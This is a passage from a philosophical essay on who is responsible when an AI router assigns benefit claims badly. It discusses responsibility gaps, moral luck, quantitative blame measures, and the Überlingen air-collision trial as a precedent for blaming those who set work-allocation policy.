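Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists, for broader reasons. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new technology. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer likewise think that everyday ideas about responsibility are adequate. In 2022 Peter Königs challenged defenders to say more precisely when gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them.

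Defenders have a good answer, at least about blame. Knowing how often errors will occur is different from knowing that a particular error will occur. Matthias anticipates and rejects the statistical reply, arguing that even if 97 percent of elevators ran within 1 percent of their best performance, that would not guarantee against errors or answer the question of responsibility. The epilepsy example is persuasive largely because the driver took a reckless risk. The agency's tests might be a sensible risk, since they could reveal that X has become better than Y and prevent many later errors. If so, the agency did nothing wrong by allowing them and isn't to blame for what happened to the man, even though it knew about the risk and controlled it.

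So someone can have control over a risk without being to blame for the harm. When nobody is to blame, it is a further question whether somebody should be. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people usually accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. But they object that comparing AI to bridges assumes we already know what reasonable care with AI is, and that leaving engineers to decide this could make matters worse. At the benefits office, someone has to decide whether knowing how good X is justifies about three extra mistakes a year. That isn't a technical question, and the vendor shouldn't settle it.

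### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is four separate problems. The arguments so far have been about the *culpability gap*, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. Large bureaucracies have long made it hard to find anyone at fault, so this gap isn't unique to machines that learn. A router could create a culpability gap only if it made a mistake that would be blameworthy in a person and that nobody behind it should have foreseen.

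In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain to one another what they are doing and why, as when a doctor can't explain to a patient a diagnosis that relied on AI. Routing could easily create this kind of gap. X can't tell the man why his claim came to X, and the manager may not be able to tell X why X gets so many hard claims. The crew member who wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar faced this kind of gap too.

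A *public accountability gap* exists when a public body can't explain its conduct to those entitled to judge it, such as a court or a parliament. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research showing that discretion in government has moved from officials who deal with the public to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work is harder to scrutinise. A router also moves the choice of caseworker toward programmers and analysts. Canada's immigration department keeps its sorting rules internal, but that doesn't create a gap if officials can explain the rules to an auditor or a judge. A gap would exist if the rules came from a learned model and nobody at the department could say why it had sent a file to a particular officer. A contractor's hand-written rules can also create a gap if the contractor won't disclose them.

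The *active responsibility gap* concerns duties to prevent harm before it happens. People may not realise that they have such a duty, or may lack the ability or motivation to act on it. At the benefits office, the vendor may think its job is to reduce a number, the agency may think that workloads are a technical matter for the vendor, and the manager may think that moving claims by hand would interfere with the system. Routing probably opens this gap more often than the others, although nobody seems to have measured it. Assigning work looks like administration, so it's easy to overlook that it affects whether someone gets their benefits. The Canadian department's statement that sorting doesn't influence officers' decisions makes this effect even easier to overlook.

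### Too many people to ask

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that an abundance of responsibility is a more likely problem with AI than a lack of it. They imagine the leader of a research group who lets an AI agent handle her email. She gives it sensible instructions, reviews what it does and corrects it, but one day it exposes a confidential draft in a way that nobody could have foreseen. She isn't at fault, but they argue that the people affected can still demand that she explain and justify herself. They call this strict moral answerability because, like strict liability in law, it doesn't depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

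The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to respond to. Baum and colleagues reply that the group leader is answerable because, although she had no chance to stop this particular leak, she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general. If the software also failed to follow her instructions, its provider is fully answerable too. Baum and colleagues say responsibility is "not a pie", so one person's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. In many of the blame experiments, however, participants had to divide a fixed total, so blaming one party more meant blaming others less.

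If this is right, the man could ask the agency, the vendor and the manager to account for the assignment without first proving that any of them was careless. That is attractive, but it doesn't refute the argument for a culpability gap, which is about who is to blame, not who must explain. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay compensation. They developed their account for a single person supervising AI agents, and they write that it would need further work to cover an institution or several people who share oversight, both of which apply to the benefits office.

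An abundance of responsible people can also look much like a responsibility gap from the outside. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, the causes included open doors that nobody had checked and flaws in the ship's design. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to distinguish a gap from the problem of many hands, in which there are people responsible. If an agency sends a claimant to the vendor and the vendor sends them back, the claimant can't tell which of the two problems they face. Baum and colleagues regard the order in which people must answer as a manageable problem of governance, but someone still has to take charge of it.

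One way to do that is for someone to volunteer. Kiener argued in 2022 that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they are, before or after it happens, much as they can give permission by consenting. The head of the agency could announce that the agency will answer for every assignment its router makes. This would give the man someone to ask, but it wouldn't make the head blameworthy, because offering to explain a mistake doesn't make someone guilty of it.

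Employers could misuse the same idea by writing contracts that require caseworkers to "take responsibility" for whatever the router sends them. X would then have agreed, probably without much choice, to be a moral crumple zone.

### How gaps and crumple zones hide each other

In a crumple zone, misplaced blame can hide a responsibility gap. Once the agency has put a mark on X's record, the matter looks closed, and nobody asks whether anyone was responsible for sending X the claim. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite John Danaher's point that people may become more eager to find a scapegoat when nobody deserves blame.

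They treat scapegoating and impunity as separate failures, and the same accident can involve both. They argue that Uber and the Arizona authorities also bore some moral culpability for the Uber crash, because Uber chose to test unsafe features on public roads and Arizona created the opportunity to attract technology companies. If they are right, the focus on the driver hid other people's responsibility, and there was no responsibility gap. To find out whether there is a gap at the benefits office, an investigator would have to set aside the undeserved blame on X and then ask whether someone else could and should have prevented the match.

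An agency or a vendor can also use the idea of a gap to hide its own responsibility after an error, by saying that the system taught itself and nobody could have known. Sparrow thinks a gap makes it wrong to use the weapon at all, and Matthias wants law and moral practice to find a way to deal with gaps. Neither meant the argument as a defence for the people who deploy such machines. An agency that says nobody could be responsible for its router's assignments still has to explain why it chose that kind of router.

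### Would a gap be bad in itself?

Sparrow thinks it matters that somebody is responsible, at least in war. He argues that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, we treat those soldiers like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give more practical reasons. People who can't be at fault have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and those who feel wronged have nobody to direct their anger at.

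*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that a programmer can often stop an error from recurring without anyone being punished. There are also ways other than punishment to show that a victim mattered, such as a funeral. Himmelreich hesitates to call gaps bad in themselves, noting that his own definition would also count harm done by an animal as a gap. Compensation doesn't require a culprit either, since taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, as Matthias observes.

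Suppose the man wins his appeal within a week. The agency pays him with interest, apologises, explains why the router sent his claim to X, and stops the router from running tests on claims like his. Investigators find that nobody was at fault. He would then seem to have nothing left to complain about except bad luck.

Suppose the agency pays him just as quickly but can't tell him why any of it happened. He still has a complaint, because a public body used its power over him and owes him its reasons. In routing, having nobody to blame seems to matter mainly through its effects, whereas failing to give the claimant an explanation wrongs him even if he gets his money. It may be different when someone has died, or when a claimant lost their home while waiting for the appeal, because paying the benefits late doesn't undo that.

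## What the person who receives the case can fairly be blamed for

Even if nobody is responsible for sending the claim to X, X denied it, and a fair manager still has to decide what to say to X about that. X can't be excused just for not having chosen the claim, because that defence would clear almost everyone who serves the public of any fault. Emergency doctors don't choose their patients either, but a doctor who treats one while drunk is plainly to blame.

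Beach argues in *Moral Luck* that the defence fails because people control which option they take, even if they don't control which options they have, and that this is the right kind of control for moral responsibility. For X, this is convincing only if one of the options was a right answer that X could have found.

### Control over the decision and over its conditions

X had control over the decision if a conscientious caseworker would have thought of a step, such as reading another page or telephoning the man, that would have led to the right answer. Control over the conditions means having a say in how many claims arrive, which papers come with them and what training the staff get. X can be to blame without that control, but bad conditions can leave X with the authority to award the claim and no way of knowing that X should award it.

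Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar point about people who oversee AI systems. To intervene, an overseer must understand that something is wrong and be able to change it. They warn against arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". X could change the outcome of the claim in all four versions of the wrong denial, so the versions differ mostly in whether X could have understood that something was wrong.

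| Version | X's control over the decision | X's control over the conditions | What X can be blamed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped papers on a quiet day | Full | Little, but the conditions were good | The denial |
| Forty claims in a day | Enough for any one claim, but not for all of them | None over the limit, some over whether to complain | Skimming the wrong claims, or keeping quiet when a complaint would have worked |
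| No training in such injuries | Little, unless X saw that the claim was too hard | Little | Guessing instead of asking for help |
| Older file missing | None in practice | None | Nothing, unless the papers hinted at it |

The version with forty claims is easy to misjudge. An appeal officer who opens one file can truthfully say that X had time to read it, because X could have spent half an hour on it and less on the others. That is true of each file, but X couldn't have spent half an hour on all forty. Anyone who reviews mistakes one at a time will therefore keep finding that X could have avoided them.

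### Two caseworkers and one misleading claim

Suppose X and Y have the same training and the same small bad habit of not reading past the summary page when it makes a claim look clear. One claim has a misleading summary, which page nine corrects. The router happens to send it to X, who denies it and gets a mark on their record, while Y's record stays clean. Is X more to blame than Y?

People are judged partly by how they respond to the moral tests they face, and they don't choose the tests. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) calls this "luck in one's circumstances", and philosophers now usually call it circumstantial luck. Nagel's example is someone who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp but might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power.

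The puzzle comes from a principle most people find obvious, that people can be judged morally for something only to the extent that it was up to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the Control Principle. It seems to follow that two people shouldn't be judged differently if they differ only in things outside their control. Neither X nor Y controlled the router's choice.

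If the claim was so misleading that even a conscientious reader would have stopped at the summary, neither caseworker is at fault and there is no blame to compare. The puzzle arises only if both are at least slightly at fault, for example because of their shared habit.

Routing also differs from Nagel's examples because someone designs the policy that determines which tests each person faces. To X, getting a misleading claim is bad luck, but an allocation policy that sends X most of the complicated medical claims will also send X most of the misleading ones. By the end of the year, X may have failed several tests that Y never faced.

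#### Are they equally blameworthy?

Michael Zimmerman thinks that people in the positions of X and Y are equally blameworthy. *Moral Luck Defended* (Hanna, 2012) describes his example of two assassins. George shoots his victim. Georg would have done the same, but a truck blocks his line of sight. Zimmerman considers them equally culpable, because Georg would freely have killed if the truck hadn't been there. George is responsible for more, because he caused a death, but he isn't responsible to a greater degree. On this view, X is to blame for a wrongful denial and Y isn't, but they deserve equal blame.

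Hanna objects that we shouldn't blame people for what they would have done. Georg was at least trying to kill someone. Hanna's character Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. By Zimmerman's reasoning, Jimmy is as culpable as someone who broke the promise.

A caseworker could easily be in Jimmy's position. Suppose Y knows that he reads long medical claims poorly after four o'clock, so he asks the manager to hold them until morning. Y would have misjudged the misleading claim at ten to five, but it seems absurd to blame him as if he had, since he took sensible care to prevent it.

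Zimmerman's defenders could say that the rule covers only people who can't avoid the situation. Hanna replies that on the day the McDonald's closed, Jimmy would then become as culpable as a promise-breaker, because he could no longer drive past it while it was open. Likewise, Y would become more blameworthy if the agency stopped letting staff hold claims until morning.

Zimmerman also considers cases where we know only what someone would probably have done. If there was a 99 percent chance that Georg would have fired, then either Georg is 99 percent as responsible as George, or there is a 99 percent chance that he is equally responsible. This matters more in an office with a router, because the router stores such a prediction for every caseworker. A manager could look up how likely Y was to get X's claim wrong and mark Y down accordingly. Hanna points out that Georg might have decided not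 to shoot when the moment came. Likewise, Y might have turned to page nine.

Hanna is right about predictions, but X and Y share an actual habit of not reading past the summary. Y did this on other claims where it happened to cause no harm. A manager who audited a sample of both caseworkers' files would find the habit in each and could reasonably say the same thing to both.

#### Does the outcome matter?

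Bernard Williams took outcomes more seriously. In his best-known example, a lorry driver hits and kills a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to feel something that even a very upset bystander wouldn't, because the driver killed the child. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. If X shrugged off the wrongful denial because the papers had been misleading, many people would think something was wrong with X.

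It is less clear that agent-regret involves blame. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) describes it as a feeling about harm for which we are causally but not morally responsible, and says that Williams expected a driver who faultlessly kills a child to feel something like self-reproach. Nagel disagrees, holding that the faultless driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. But if the driver had neglected to have his brakes checked and this contributed to the death, he will blame himself for the death, although he would have blamed himself only slightly for the brakes if no child had run out.

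The best objection to letting the outcome determine how much someone is blamed is that the neglect is the same whatever the outcome. If the man with the back injury had turned out to be ineligible, the same skimming by X would have led to a correct denial and no mark against X. Nagel doubts that we can ever stop judging people by results, but he still says that judging them this way is close to strict liability and seems irrational as a moral position.

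So X's regret is appropriate, but the agency shouldn't treat it as a confession. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues for finding ways to respond, without blame, to people who cause harm through no fault of their own, and looks to tort law and restorative justice for ideas. At the benefits office, X could call the man, apologise and help start his payments. That would be easier if an apology didn't go on X's record as an admission of fault.

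### Should X have refused the claim?

If X kept a claim that was too difficult, some people would hold X fully responsible for the result, whatever the conditions were. They could argue that a professional must refuse work beyond their competence. A surgeon who has never performed an operation, for example, shouldn't try it alone just because the patient is on the list.

This is a good argument when X could have refused, knew there was a reason to, and could have done so reasonably safely. Refusing may not have been possible if the software had no way to return a claim or if Y was already full. It may also have been pointless if a returned claim would have gone to someone with even less training.

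Knowing when to refuse a case is hard because people who lack the relevant knowledge often can't tell that they lack it. X thought the gap in the man's employment record had an obvious meaning, so the claim didn't seem difficult. The router had estimated that X was more likely than Y to deny the claim wrongly, but X never saw the estimates. An agency that withholds such estimates from its staff has little reason to blame them for not recognising their limits.

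How far X can be excused for keeping a case depends on how risky it is to return it. A manager's irritation doesn't excuse X for keeping a claim when a wrong decision could cost someone their income, but the prospect of losing a job might excuse a good deal. In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, workers had to justify departing from the system but not following it, so refusing a case can be hard even when it is allowed.

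A duty to refuse work beyond one's competence doesn't help much when X receives forty claims in a day. X may be competent to decide each claim but unable to decide all forty properly. X would have to refuse some of the claims, and returning the last ten wouldn't correct a mistake in the third.

When X plainly should have refused the claim, X is at fault for keeping it, but that doesn't make X responsible for the workload limit or for a policy of sending difficult claims to untrained staff.

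### Did X accept the blame along with the job?

X took a paid job that involves deciding and signing claims, so it seems reasonable to say that X accepted accountability for the decisions.

X accepted a duty to answer for them, but answering for a decision is different from being to blame for it. Baum and colleagues distinguish several replies that someone can give when called to account. X could justify the denial by showing that it was the right decision on the papers. X could concede that it was wrong but offer an excuse, such as having had no way to know about the older file. X could also say that the job did not require X to guard against the harm. Blame is appropriate only if no such reply succeeds.

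Baum and colleagues borrow the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had a duty to prevent beforehand. X had a duty to read claims carefully and to ask about anything odd, but X's job never included deciding how many years of papers come with a claim. Baum and colleagues are writing about people who deploy AI agents and set the rules for them, so their account fits the agency better than it fits X.

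The job may also have changed after X took it. X may have accepted a mixture of easy and hard claims before the agency gave the easy ones to a machine and the very hard ones to X. Anyone who takes a job accepts some bad luck, including the occasional misleading claim. But it's hard to argue that X agreed in advance to every change in the allocation policy, especially if nobody mentioned the changes.

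### Would sharing the blame make people careless?

A more practical argument is that X will stop trying if X can always blame the agency, the vendor or the manager. This is a serious worry, because a caseworker who expects to have an excuse for every mistake may well read cases less carefully.

However, holding the agency responsible doesn't excuse X. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, mention a principle of American tort law under which a wrongdoer is no less responsible because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. They imagine two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a valuable bottle at the same moment. If Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full price from Suzy. In the same way, X and the agency can each bear full blame for their own part.

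Blame also makes people more careful only where more care would have helped. If the agency disciplines X over a file that never arrived, X can't fix the problem by reading more carefully. X might instead award every doubtful claim, avoid medical cases or stop reporting mistakes. If the threat of blame keeps people careful, the agency needs to face it too, because an agency that can always blame X has less reason to check whether forty claims a day is too many.

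### Can anyone calculate X's share?

Computer scientists and engineers have tried to put numbers on responsibility. Chockler and Halpern start by asking how close someone's action came to deciding the outcome on its own. If $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action, the degree of responsibility is

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

and it is zero if the action wasn't a cause at all. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so $k = 0$ and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has 1/6.

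Their degree of blame takes account of what the person knew before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations $s$ that the person considered possible, weighted by how likely each seemed:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s)\, r(s)$$

Investigators can instead base blame on what the person should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's dangerous side effect has a degree of blame of zero based on what they knew, but perhaps a high one based on what they should have known if the side effect is well documented.

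One of Chockler and Halpern's examples is a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The benefits office could have a similar case. Ten caseworkers, including X, each receive one claim, and the ten claims look the same on paper. Everyone knows that one of the ten claimants is eligible. The older files would show which one, but the agency has decided not to send them. All ten caseworkers deny their claims, and X's claimant turns out to be the eligible one. For the outcome that an eligible person was denied, the figures are:

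| | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.1 |
| Each of the other nine caseworkers | 0 | 0.1 |
| The agency, for leaving out the older files | 1 | 1 |

X's denial made the difference, but beforehand there was only a one in ten chance that it would. The agency could be certain that somebody would be wrongly denied, and sending the files would have prevented that, whoever the person was. Both sides of the argument about luck can have a point, because X is responsible for something the other nine aren't, yet all ten are equally to blame.

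This "blame" isn't a judgement that anyone did wrong. The agency assigns a cost of 10 to a wrongful denial and 4 to a wrongful award. With a 10 percent chance that the claimant is eligible, denying has an expected cost of 1.0 and awarding has one of 3.6, so X followed the agency's own priorities. The agency may also have had a good reason, such as privacy, for leaving out the files. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgements need.

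*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that, in work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, the measure predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than two simpler models did. This finding doesn't show whether people's judgements are fair.

#### A measure based on information

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of the outcome remains uncertain once we know what the machine did. Their measure is

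$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

where $Z$ is the action taken, $Y$ is what the machine produced, and $H$ is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The person's share is 1 if the action is independent of the machine and 0 if the machine settles it completely. In their model of a weapon operator, the share fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, even though the person had the final say.

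In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found that the predicted shares correlated strongly with people's actual behaviour and with how much they felt they had contributed. The exception was people who were bad at the task, who relied too little on a machine that was much better. (The 2019 paper misprints the expanded formula, whose numerator should be $H(X,Y) - H(Y)$, as in the 2018 paper.)

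Both papers are about machines that advise a person about the answer, and the measure gives odd results for a router. Suppose the router awards 8,000 of 10,000 claims and defers the other 2,000 to caseworkers, who deny half of them. If $Y$ records only whether the router deferred a claim, the caseworkers' share is about 43 percent across all the office's decisions. For the same work, their share is 100 percent when only the deferred claims are counted, because knowing that the router deferred a claim doesn't help to predict the answer.

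Adding the router's estimates to $Y$ creates another problem. X's judgment and the router's estimates are based on many of the same papers, so they will often point to the same conclusion. This would lower X's calculated share, even though X never saw the estimates.

For a single past decision, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose a score for how reasonable the person's action was. It compares the expected value $U$ of the chosen action with that of the best one:

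$$\text{reasonableness} = \frac{e^{U(\text{chosen})}}{e^{U(\text{best})}}$$

In their example, someone ignores an alarm because of strong evidence against it, and the alarm turns out to be right. The chance of this was only 8 percent, so the decision scores 1, meaning it was entirely reasonable. X's denial in the case of the ten claims also scores 1, which seems fair.

If the papers had instead shown a 90 percent chance that the man was eligible, the expected costs would have been 9 for denying and 0.4 for awarding, and the denial would have scored about 0.0002. If the agency had written its costs as 1 and 0.4 instead of 10 and 4, the same denial would have scored 0.42. A score that depends so heavily on the units is a poor basis for discipline. The score is also based on what the person knew, so an X who skipped the medical papers could score as well as an X who never received them. Chockler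 and Halpern's option of using what someone should have known avoids this second problem.

#### Who did the assigning?

Neither approach deals well with the fact that somebody else gave X the claim. In the case of the ten claims, suppose the router had swapped X's claim with a colleague's. The colleague would also have denied it, so the assignment made no difference to the man, but it decided whose record the mistake went on. Both measures cover only the decision on his claim and leave out the harm to X.

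The assignment made a difference to the man if Y would have awarded the claim. Chockler and Halpern's method can then give the assignment a degree of responsibility of 1, but this is a score for an event. Whoever draws up the model still has to attribute that event to the agency that set the costs, the vendor that trained the router or the manager who filled Y's week. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also considers what each party could know, and *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers what each was able to do. These newer methods would help to separate X's responsibility from the agency's, provided the model includes the agency.

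Douer and Meyer discuss people who have a duty without enough authority to carry it out, which they call a "responsibility-authority double bind". Their formula wouldn't show that X was in one. Because X had complete authority over the answer, the formula gives X 100 percent of the responsibility for the deferred claims, whether the router sent ten claims that day or forty.

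## Whether those who set the allocation policy can be held to account

The benefits agency, not X, decided that X would receive forty claims in a day and get the very hard ones in an unbroken run, or at least allowed it. The unbroken run raises X's yearly errors on 1,000 very hard claims from 150 to 210.

The agency owes an explanation for this whether or not it did anything wrong, but blaming it needs more of an argument.

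### The case against the agency

The argument for blaming the agency goes like this:

1. The agency chose the router's objective, its thresholds and the limits on each caseworker's workload.
2. It could foresee roughly how many claims would go wrong under that policy, though not which ones.
3. It could have lowered that number at a reasonable cost.
4. It did not.
5. Therefore the agency is at fault for the errors that the better policy would have prevented.

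At the benefits office, the conclusion covers only 60 of X's 210 errors, since X would have made the others anyway.

The agency could predict fairly precisely how many very hard claims X would get wrong each year. If X has a 21 percent chance of getting each one wrong, and the errors are independent, the yearly total will fall between about 185 and 235 in 19 years out of 20. The agency may have had an excuse in the first year, because the router was trained on data from when X's work was more varied and predicted only 150 errors. But studies of radiologists had already linked long sessions to worse accuracy, so the agency had a reason to check. By the second year, it had little excuse for not having done so.

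The extra work needed to prevent these errors is harder to judge. Going back to an even split of the hard claims would take no extra work and prevent 10 errors. Breaking up X's run of very hard claims might prevent more. Suppose X's error rate on those claims stayed at 15 percent when X did two simple claims after each one. X would take 2,000 simple claims from the machine and get 2 percent of them wrong, compared with the machine's 1 percent. That would add 20 errors, but X would make 60 fewer on the very hard claims. At ten minutes each, the simple claims would take about 333 hours a year, or a little over eight hours for each of the 40 errors avoided.

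The extra staff time seems worthwhile if an error can leave someone without an income, but less clearly so if the office has no hours to spare and other claimants would have to wait months longer. Most disputes about an allocation policy will probably be about whether the extra time is justified, since nearly any policy could produce fewer errors with more staff.

### The night shift at Zurich

Courts have judged people who allocated work badly, although in the best-known cases the allocation was a staff roster and involved no AI.

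On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Swiss company Skyguide was controlling that airspace from Zurich, where Peter Nielsen was the only controller at work because his colleague had gone to rest. Nielsen was covering two screens and two radio frequencies. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and, without his knowledge, the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. A delayed Airbus took up most of his attention.

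Forty-three seconds before the collision, Nielsen told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems issued commands for the jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend, but the jet's crew kept following Nielsen's instruction. The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) lists his late instruction and the crew's continued descent as the immediate causes.

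The investigators also looked at how Nielsen came to be alone. Three controllers used to work the night shift, so that two could be on duty while one took a break. Controllers unofficially made a custom of extending that break when traffic was light. Staff shortages later cut the shift to two, but the custom continued, leaving one controller in charge of everything. The night shift had no written rules apart from the roster, and nobody had assessed the risk. Swiss authorities had already questioned the daytime procedure because of two near misses in Zurich's airspace, both while a controller was working alone under it. Skyguide's Zurich centre replied that the practice was common in other countries.

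Nielsen bore some of the blame. BFU concluded that one controller could generally have handled the three aircraft safely, and that Nielsen didn't call his colleague because he thought so too. By the time he realised the telephones weren't working, it was too late to get help.

A Swiss court tried eight Skyguide employees in 2007 for negligent homicide. Some of them blamed Nielsen, who had been killed in 2004 by a man who lost his wife and children in the crash. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* reports that the court convicted three managers and the maintenance project leader, and found that having two controllers on duty could have prevented the collision. The managers received suspended one-year prison sentences. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) quotes the judge, Rainer Hohler, as saying that leaving the centre to one controller at night "goes completely against air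 traffic security principles".

The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had been resting, partly because working alone was common practice when traffic was light, according to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022), an aviation safety site's summary of the case. It found the managers guilty of tolerating that practice.

Prosecutors never charged the head of Skyguide. According to SKYbrary, they said the head did not know about the conditions and had no "direct responsibility" for them. This is a worrying precedent for routing, because the head of an agency could avoid charges by never asking how the router affects caseworkers.

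### What the agency could say in its defence

Nobody could have foreseen that the claim from the man with the back injury would go wrong, but the argument only requires the agency to have foreseen how many claims would. The court convicted the managers at Zurich even though they didn't know which planes would collide, or when. Every policy leads to some errors, so foreseeing them isn't enough for blame. The argument therefore counts only errors that the agency could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

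Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind famous disasters, such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion, were usually well known beforehand. This supports the premise about foresight, but such examples can mislead because investigators look for warnings after a disaster, while few people study the places where similar warnings were not followed by one. Other control centres also left one person on duty, apparently without a collision. A routing policy is easier to judge fairly because an auditor can examine all its results instead of working back from the worst one.

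The agency could also point out that X made the decision. Lawyers ask whether someone's later act broke the chain of causation between the first person's conduct and the harm. A deliberate wrong may break it, but an ordinary mistake usually doesn't if the first person should have expected it. If X denied a claim out of spite, the schedule would have little to do with it. But the agency can predict that a tired caseworker will misread files, which is the danger of the unbroken run. The managers in the Swiss trial tried this defence by blaming the controllers. Judge Hohler refused to excuse anyone on the ground that somebody else could have prevented the disaster, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*.

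This doesn't clear X, who can be at fault for skimming a file while the agency is at fault for making skimming more likely.

#### A policy that nobody wrote

If the router learned its policy from data, the agency may say that nobody chose to give X an unbroken run of very hard claims. Nobody really chose the night shift arrangement at Zurich either. It grew out of a custom about breaks and a shortage of staff, and the court still blamed the managers who let it continue. Someone with the authority and good reason to stop a practice can be at fault for leaving it in place.

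People also make many of the choices that determine what a router learns. Kroll and colleagues count choosing the metrics and setting the objective among the human parts of an AI system. They cite a model that American health care providers used to allocate extra care, which measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure had caused it.

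The same could happen at the benefits office. If the agency counts a denial as wrong only after a successful appeal, caseworkers will appear very accurate in the router's data when they handle claimants who rarely appeal. The router might then send those claimants to whoever denies them most often. An official would have chosen to measure errors by appeals, even though none would have written a rule to route claimants this way.

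The agency's defence is stronger when the pattern is new. If a router produces an unusual combination of claims that tires people out, and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, the agency isn't at fault until it has had a chance to notice.

#### A policy that reduces errors overall

The agency's best defence may be that its policy works. The office made 460 errors a year when people decided everything, and now it makes 390. Breaking the totals down by kind of claim shows who benefited:

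| Kind of claim | People decide everything | Current policy | Current policy without the unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 simple | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 1,000 moderately hard | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 very hard | 225 | 210 | 150 |
| All | 460 | 390 | 330 |

The agency deserves credit for the improvement, but the figures show that it could have reduced errors to 330. A hospital that saves more patients than it used to can still be negligent if it doesn't sterilise its instruments. Even if breaking up the run cost too much, the agency could have split the hard claims evenly and left the simple ones to the machine, which would have resulted in 380 errors.

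People with moderately hard claims are worse off under the new policy, with or without the unbroken run. They get 25 more wrong decisions a year because the router saves X for the very hard claims. Without the unbroken run, saving X might well be justified, because it would prevent 75 errors on very hard claims. Under the current policy it prevents only 15, fewer than the 25 it causes. Either way, nobody asked these claimants to give up their chance of getting the better caseworker. The agency owes them an explanation of why they lost it, even if it has done nothing wrong, and citing a fall in total errors doesn't provide one.

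#### When everyone set only a part

Responsibility for the schedule is also divided. The vendor built a model that ignores long runs, the agency set the workload limits, and the manager made X the only caseworker on the rota for the very hard claims. Each could say that their own part was harmless, and might be right, because the trouble comes from the combination of all three.

This is the problem of many hands, but here one party, the agency, has authority over the whole policy. It can ask the vendor what the model leaves out, change the limits and give the manager different instructions. If the vendor concealed that its predictions ignored fatigue, most of the fault shifts to the vendor. If the manager knew that X was exhausted and could have moved claims by hand, some of the fault is the manager's. The Swiss court took roughly this approach when it convicted a project leader and three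 managers and acquitted the other defendants.

Delegating the work may not transfer the duty either. Germany had left the airspace around Überlingen to Skyguide. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reports that a court in Constance still held the German state responsible for the collision, because the state had never effectively transferred its task of keeping that airspace safe. The ruling depended on Germany's constitution, so it doesn't settle what a benefits agency owes. Still, an agency with a legal duty to decide claims properly would have trouble arguing that its contract with a software vendor transferred that duty.

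Sometimes the fault lies above the agency. If a parliament gives the agency half the money it needs, forty claims a day may be the best it can do. The agency should say so publicly, because otherwise the marks will go on X's record and nobody will connect them with the budget.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

Patients harmed by poor staffing usually bring civil claims. A hospital often has to pay because an employee was negligent. To win such a claim, the patient must show that a particular nurse or doctor did something wrong. Pennsylvania also lets patients claim that the hospital itself was negligent. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the state's Supreme Court recognised four duties that a hospital owes its patients independently of its doctors and staff, as Judge Kunselman (2023) noted in a dissent in a later case. One is to adopt and enforce adequate rules for patient care.

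Pennsylvania courts have described a breach of these duties as "a kind of systemic negligence". One of their examples is a hospital where patients routinely get infections because nurses leave catheters in the same spot for too long. The hospital should notice the pattern but makes no rule about moving catheters. The nurses may be careless too, but each sees only a few patients, while the hospital can see all the infections.

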